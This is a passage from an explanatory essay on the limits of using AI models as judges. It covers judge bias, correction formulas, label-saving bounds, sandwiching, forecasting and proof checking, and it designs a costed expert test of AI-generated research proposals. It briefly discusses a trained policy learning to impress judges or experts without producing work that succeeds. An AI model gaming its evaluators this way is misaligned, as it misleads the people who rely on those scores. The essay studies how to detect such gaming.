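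For one pair of students, the average excess was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they came from older series by the same developers. Students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no excess. The excess was 5.2% when the students learned from a teacher's preferences between answers, which is closer to training on a judge's verdicts. Hiding the students' names would not help much, because the judges already failed to recognise their own students' writing. But a small classifier could tell the students apart 82% of the time, so the training had affected their style.

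*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, on yes/no questions, even a judge that favours neither model can rank two models in the wrong order if both are better than the judge. Suppose a judge has the right answer to 80 of 100 such questions and the wrong answer to the other 20. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 of the others, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 of the others. On those other 20 questions, the judge marks every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right, so it gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85, when the true scores are 85 and 95.

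### Correcting a judge with human marks

A developer might try to correct for a judge's mistakes. The usual method is to mark a sample by hand, estimate how often the judge accepts good and bad answers, and calculate

share of good answers = (share accepted − acceptance rate for bad answers) / (acceptance rate for good answers − acceptance rate for bad answers)

If half of the untrained policy's answers are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, it accepts 55% overall. The formula correctly converts this to 50%. Suppose training leaves half of the answers bad but makes the bad ones more convincing, so that the judge accepts 40% of them. It then accepts 65% overall, and the formula, which still uses the old error rates, gives 64%. The corrected figure rises by 14 points although the share of good answers has not changed.

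*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models through a judge is more fragile than scoring one, because the same correction may not suit both. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) simulated four agents for which the judge made different errors. A correction that used one set of error rates for all four never recovered the true ranking in 250 attempts. When people marked a random sample of each agent's work, the bias stayed below 0.3 percentage points.

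With such a sample, the simplest estimate for a policy is

judge's average score on all answers + average of (human mark − judge's score) on the sample

The second term removes the judge's bias for that particular policy. The judge can then save some human marking without distorting the result, but Dorner and colleagues proved that the saving is limited. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, it can at best halve the number of human labels. The limit depends on ρ, the correlation between the human marks and the judge's scores:

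labels needed with the judge ≥ labels needed without it × (1 − ρ²)

The theorem assumes that marks and scores are yes or no, that the human marks are correct, and that the developer picks the sample at random. The estimate must be right on average and use only the marks and scores, without modelling how they depend on the question. If the judge agrees with the human marks at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then ρ² can't exceed one half. Comparing these two rates makes sense when judging is about as hard as answering. The limit also extends to judges that give probabilities, if these are combined with human marks in the standard way.

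The actual saving is often much smaller. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time and a judge accepts 87.5% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, the judge also agrees with the truth 80% of the time. Yet ρ² is only 0.14, so the judge replaces about 140 of 1,000 human labels. If judging were easier and the judge were right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer, ρ² would be 0.73 and the judge would replace about 730. In tests with yes/no scores, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

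### Signals from outside the models

Human marking works for almost any task, but the marks have to stay hidden from the training loop, like the audits that protected self-judging loops. Markers also shouldn't see a model's verdict before they give their own. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's assessment tended to agree with it even when it was clearly wrong. They also suggest planting false verdicts among those that people are asked to check, to find out whether the checkers are still paying attention.

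Ordinary markers may be unable to judge a capable model's answers. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study this problem, called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less expert group supervises training, and the more expert group only evaluates the result. For example, people without medical training could write the rubrics and correct the judge, and specialists could mark the final answers. If the specialists find an improvement that the supervisors could not have recognised, the training method has gone beyond its supervision. The judge must also lack the specialists' knowledge, or it could pass that knowledge on. Sandwiching can't directly test questions beyond every expert, so success there can only be inferred.

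Events can settle some questions that no expert can answer in advance. A developer can ask both policies for the probability of future events, wait for the outcomes and compare the average squared errors. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% has an error of 0.04 and a forecast of 60% has an error of 0.16. A persuasive argument for the wrong outcome does not reduce the error. However, the developer needs many unrelated events, because fifty questions about one election may all depend on who wins. Waiting is also impractical for the effects that concerned Christiano, which take decades to appear.

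Experiments can contradict even careful expert opinion. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for language-technology projects. Experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. Each researcher worked on one idea for about 100 hours without knowing its source, and other experts then reviewed the finished projects.

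| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, before the project | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Effectiveness, after the project | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall, before the project | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Overall, after the project | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost significantly more than the human ones on both measures. With only 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and current models may well produce better ideas. But the experts' first impressions predicted the results poorly, so a policy could learn to write proposals that impress experts without learning to write ones that work.

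Mathematics has the most reliable outside signal. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so a fluent but invalid argument fails. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with code for a proof checker, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). A proof that passes the checker is valid however the model learned to write it, so even a model trained only on a judge's verdicts could show its ability this way. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, and the checker doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving.

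### A test for research proposals

Research proposals have no answer key, but experts can read them and researchers can carry some out. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the starting model graded each plan against ten criteria that other models had extracted from a published paper with the same goal. In a 225-hour study, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the starting model's for 70% of the goals. The gains carried over to other fields, though the evidence there came from a panel of model judges.

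The expert study provides an independent measure, but it doesn't show whether the grader could have found equally good plans among many attempts by the starting model, and nobody carried out the plans. A fuller test could keep the same training method, train on machine learning goals, and hold out experimental psychology to test the model on a new kind of question. Both fields have projects that one person can finish within three months. The developer would write down the comparisons and the conditions for success before training. Researchers would supply unpublished goals for the test, so no model could have read the results.

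Experts would compare one proposal by the trained policy with one from each of these sources:

- the starting policy, writing a single proposal;
- the starting policy, writing up to 64 proposals from which the training grader picks the best;
- a control policy, trained for as many steps with a grader that rewards only length and layout.

The control shows how much training achieves without any judgment of content, much as the policy's own majority vote did in Yue and Vance's experiment. All proposals have the same word limit. During training the grader uses a rubric based on a finished paper, but a user with a new goal has no such paper, so in the main comparison the grader picks the best of the 64 using only general guidelines. The developer could add a harder comparison in which the grader has a full rubric.

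The number of pairs depends on the smallest win rate, p, that the test should detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, it is

pairs = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 1.28 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

This gives 62 pairs for a win rate of 70%, 113 for 65% and 259 for 60%. (Ansari and colleagues calculated about 114 for 65%.) Only one expert should mark each pair. Dorner and Hardt prove in *Don't Label Twice* that when labels are noisy and the budget is fixed, labeling more items once each identifies the better of two classifiers more reliably than labeling fewer items several times. The same probably holds for proposals.

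An expert's taste affects all of that expert's verdicts, so the pairs are not fully independent. If each expert marks ten pairs and the correlation between verdicts from the same expert is 0.05, the test needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many pairs as it would if the verdicts were independent.

| Trained policy compared with | Field | Win rate to detect | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, single proposal | Machine learning | 70% | 90 |
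| Control policy | Machine learning | 60% | 380 |
| Starting policy, best of up to 64 | Machine learning | 60% | 380 |
| Starting policy, best of up to 64 | Psychology | 60% | 380 |

All 1,230 comparisons would cost $61,500 at the $50 that Si and colleagues paid for each review. A 60% win rate is a larger gain than it may seem, because if experts recognise the better proposal 80% of the time, the trained policy wrote the better one for two-thirds of the goals. The test is also demanding. If every true win rate only just reaches its target, all four comparisons will succeed about 66% of the time.

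A model judge would not reduce the experts' work much. Suppose the trained policy wins 60% of the time and the judge agrees with the experts 75% of the time, whichever proposal they prefer. Because the judge's agreement rate is higher than the policy's win rate, the theorem about halving the labels doesn't apply, but the general formula does. Here ρ² is 0.24, so the judge would reduce the number of pairs the experts need to label from 380 to about 290.

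Experts should judge which project in each pair is more likely to succeed and, separately, which is more worth doing. Their answers to the first question can show whether the policy has become more capable. The second question depends on values, so for some research the developer should also ask the people the results would affect.

The last stage is to carry out a random selection of the machine-learning proposals by the trained policy and by the starting policy with selection. In Si and colleagues' study, the overall scores from individual reviews had a standard deviation of about 1.5. To detect a difference of one point, each group needs

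2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × 1.5² / 1² ≈ 48 projects

Averaging four reviews per project should reduce the variation, so this estimate is conservative. Detecting a difference as small as the 0.56 points between the human and AI projects would require about 150 projects per group. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, 96 projects with four reviews each would cost about $275,000, plus computing. The researchers who carry out the projects must not know which policy wrote a proposal, and must record every change they make to it, because a good researcher can fix a poor plan.

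If the trained policy's proposals beat single proposals from the starting policy but not the ones the grader selects, training has reduced the computation needed to produce good proposals without making them better than those the grader could already find. If they beat the selected proposals in machine learning but not in psychology, that would suggest the policy has learned what works in one field. If experts prefer the trained policy's proposals but the finished projects are no better, the policy has probably learned to appeal to readers. Once the developer has used these results to change the training, the next version needs to be tested with new goals and new marks.
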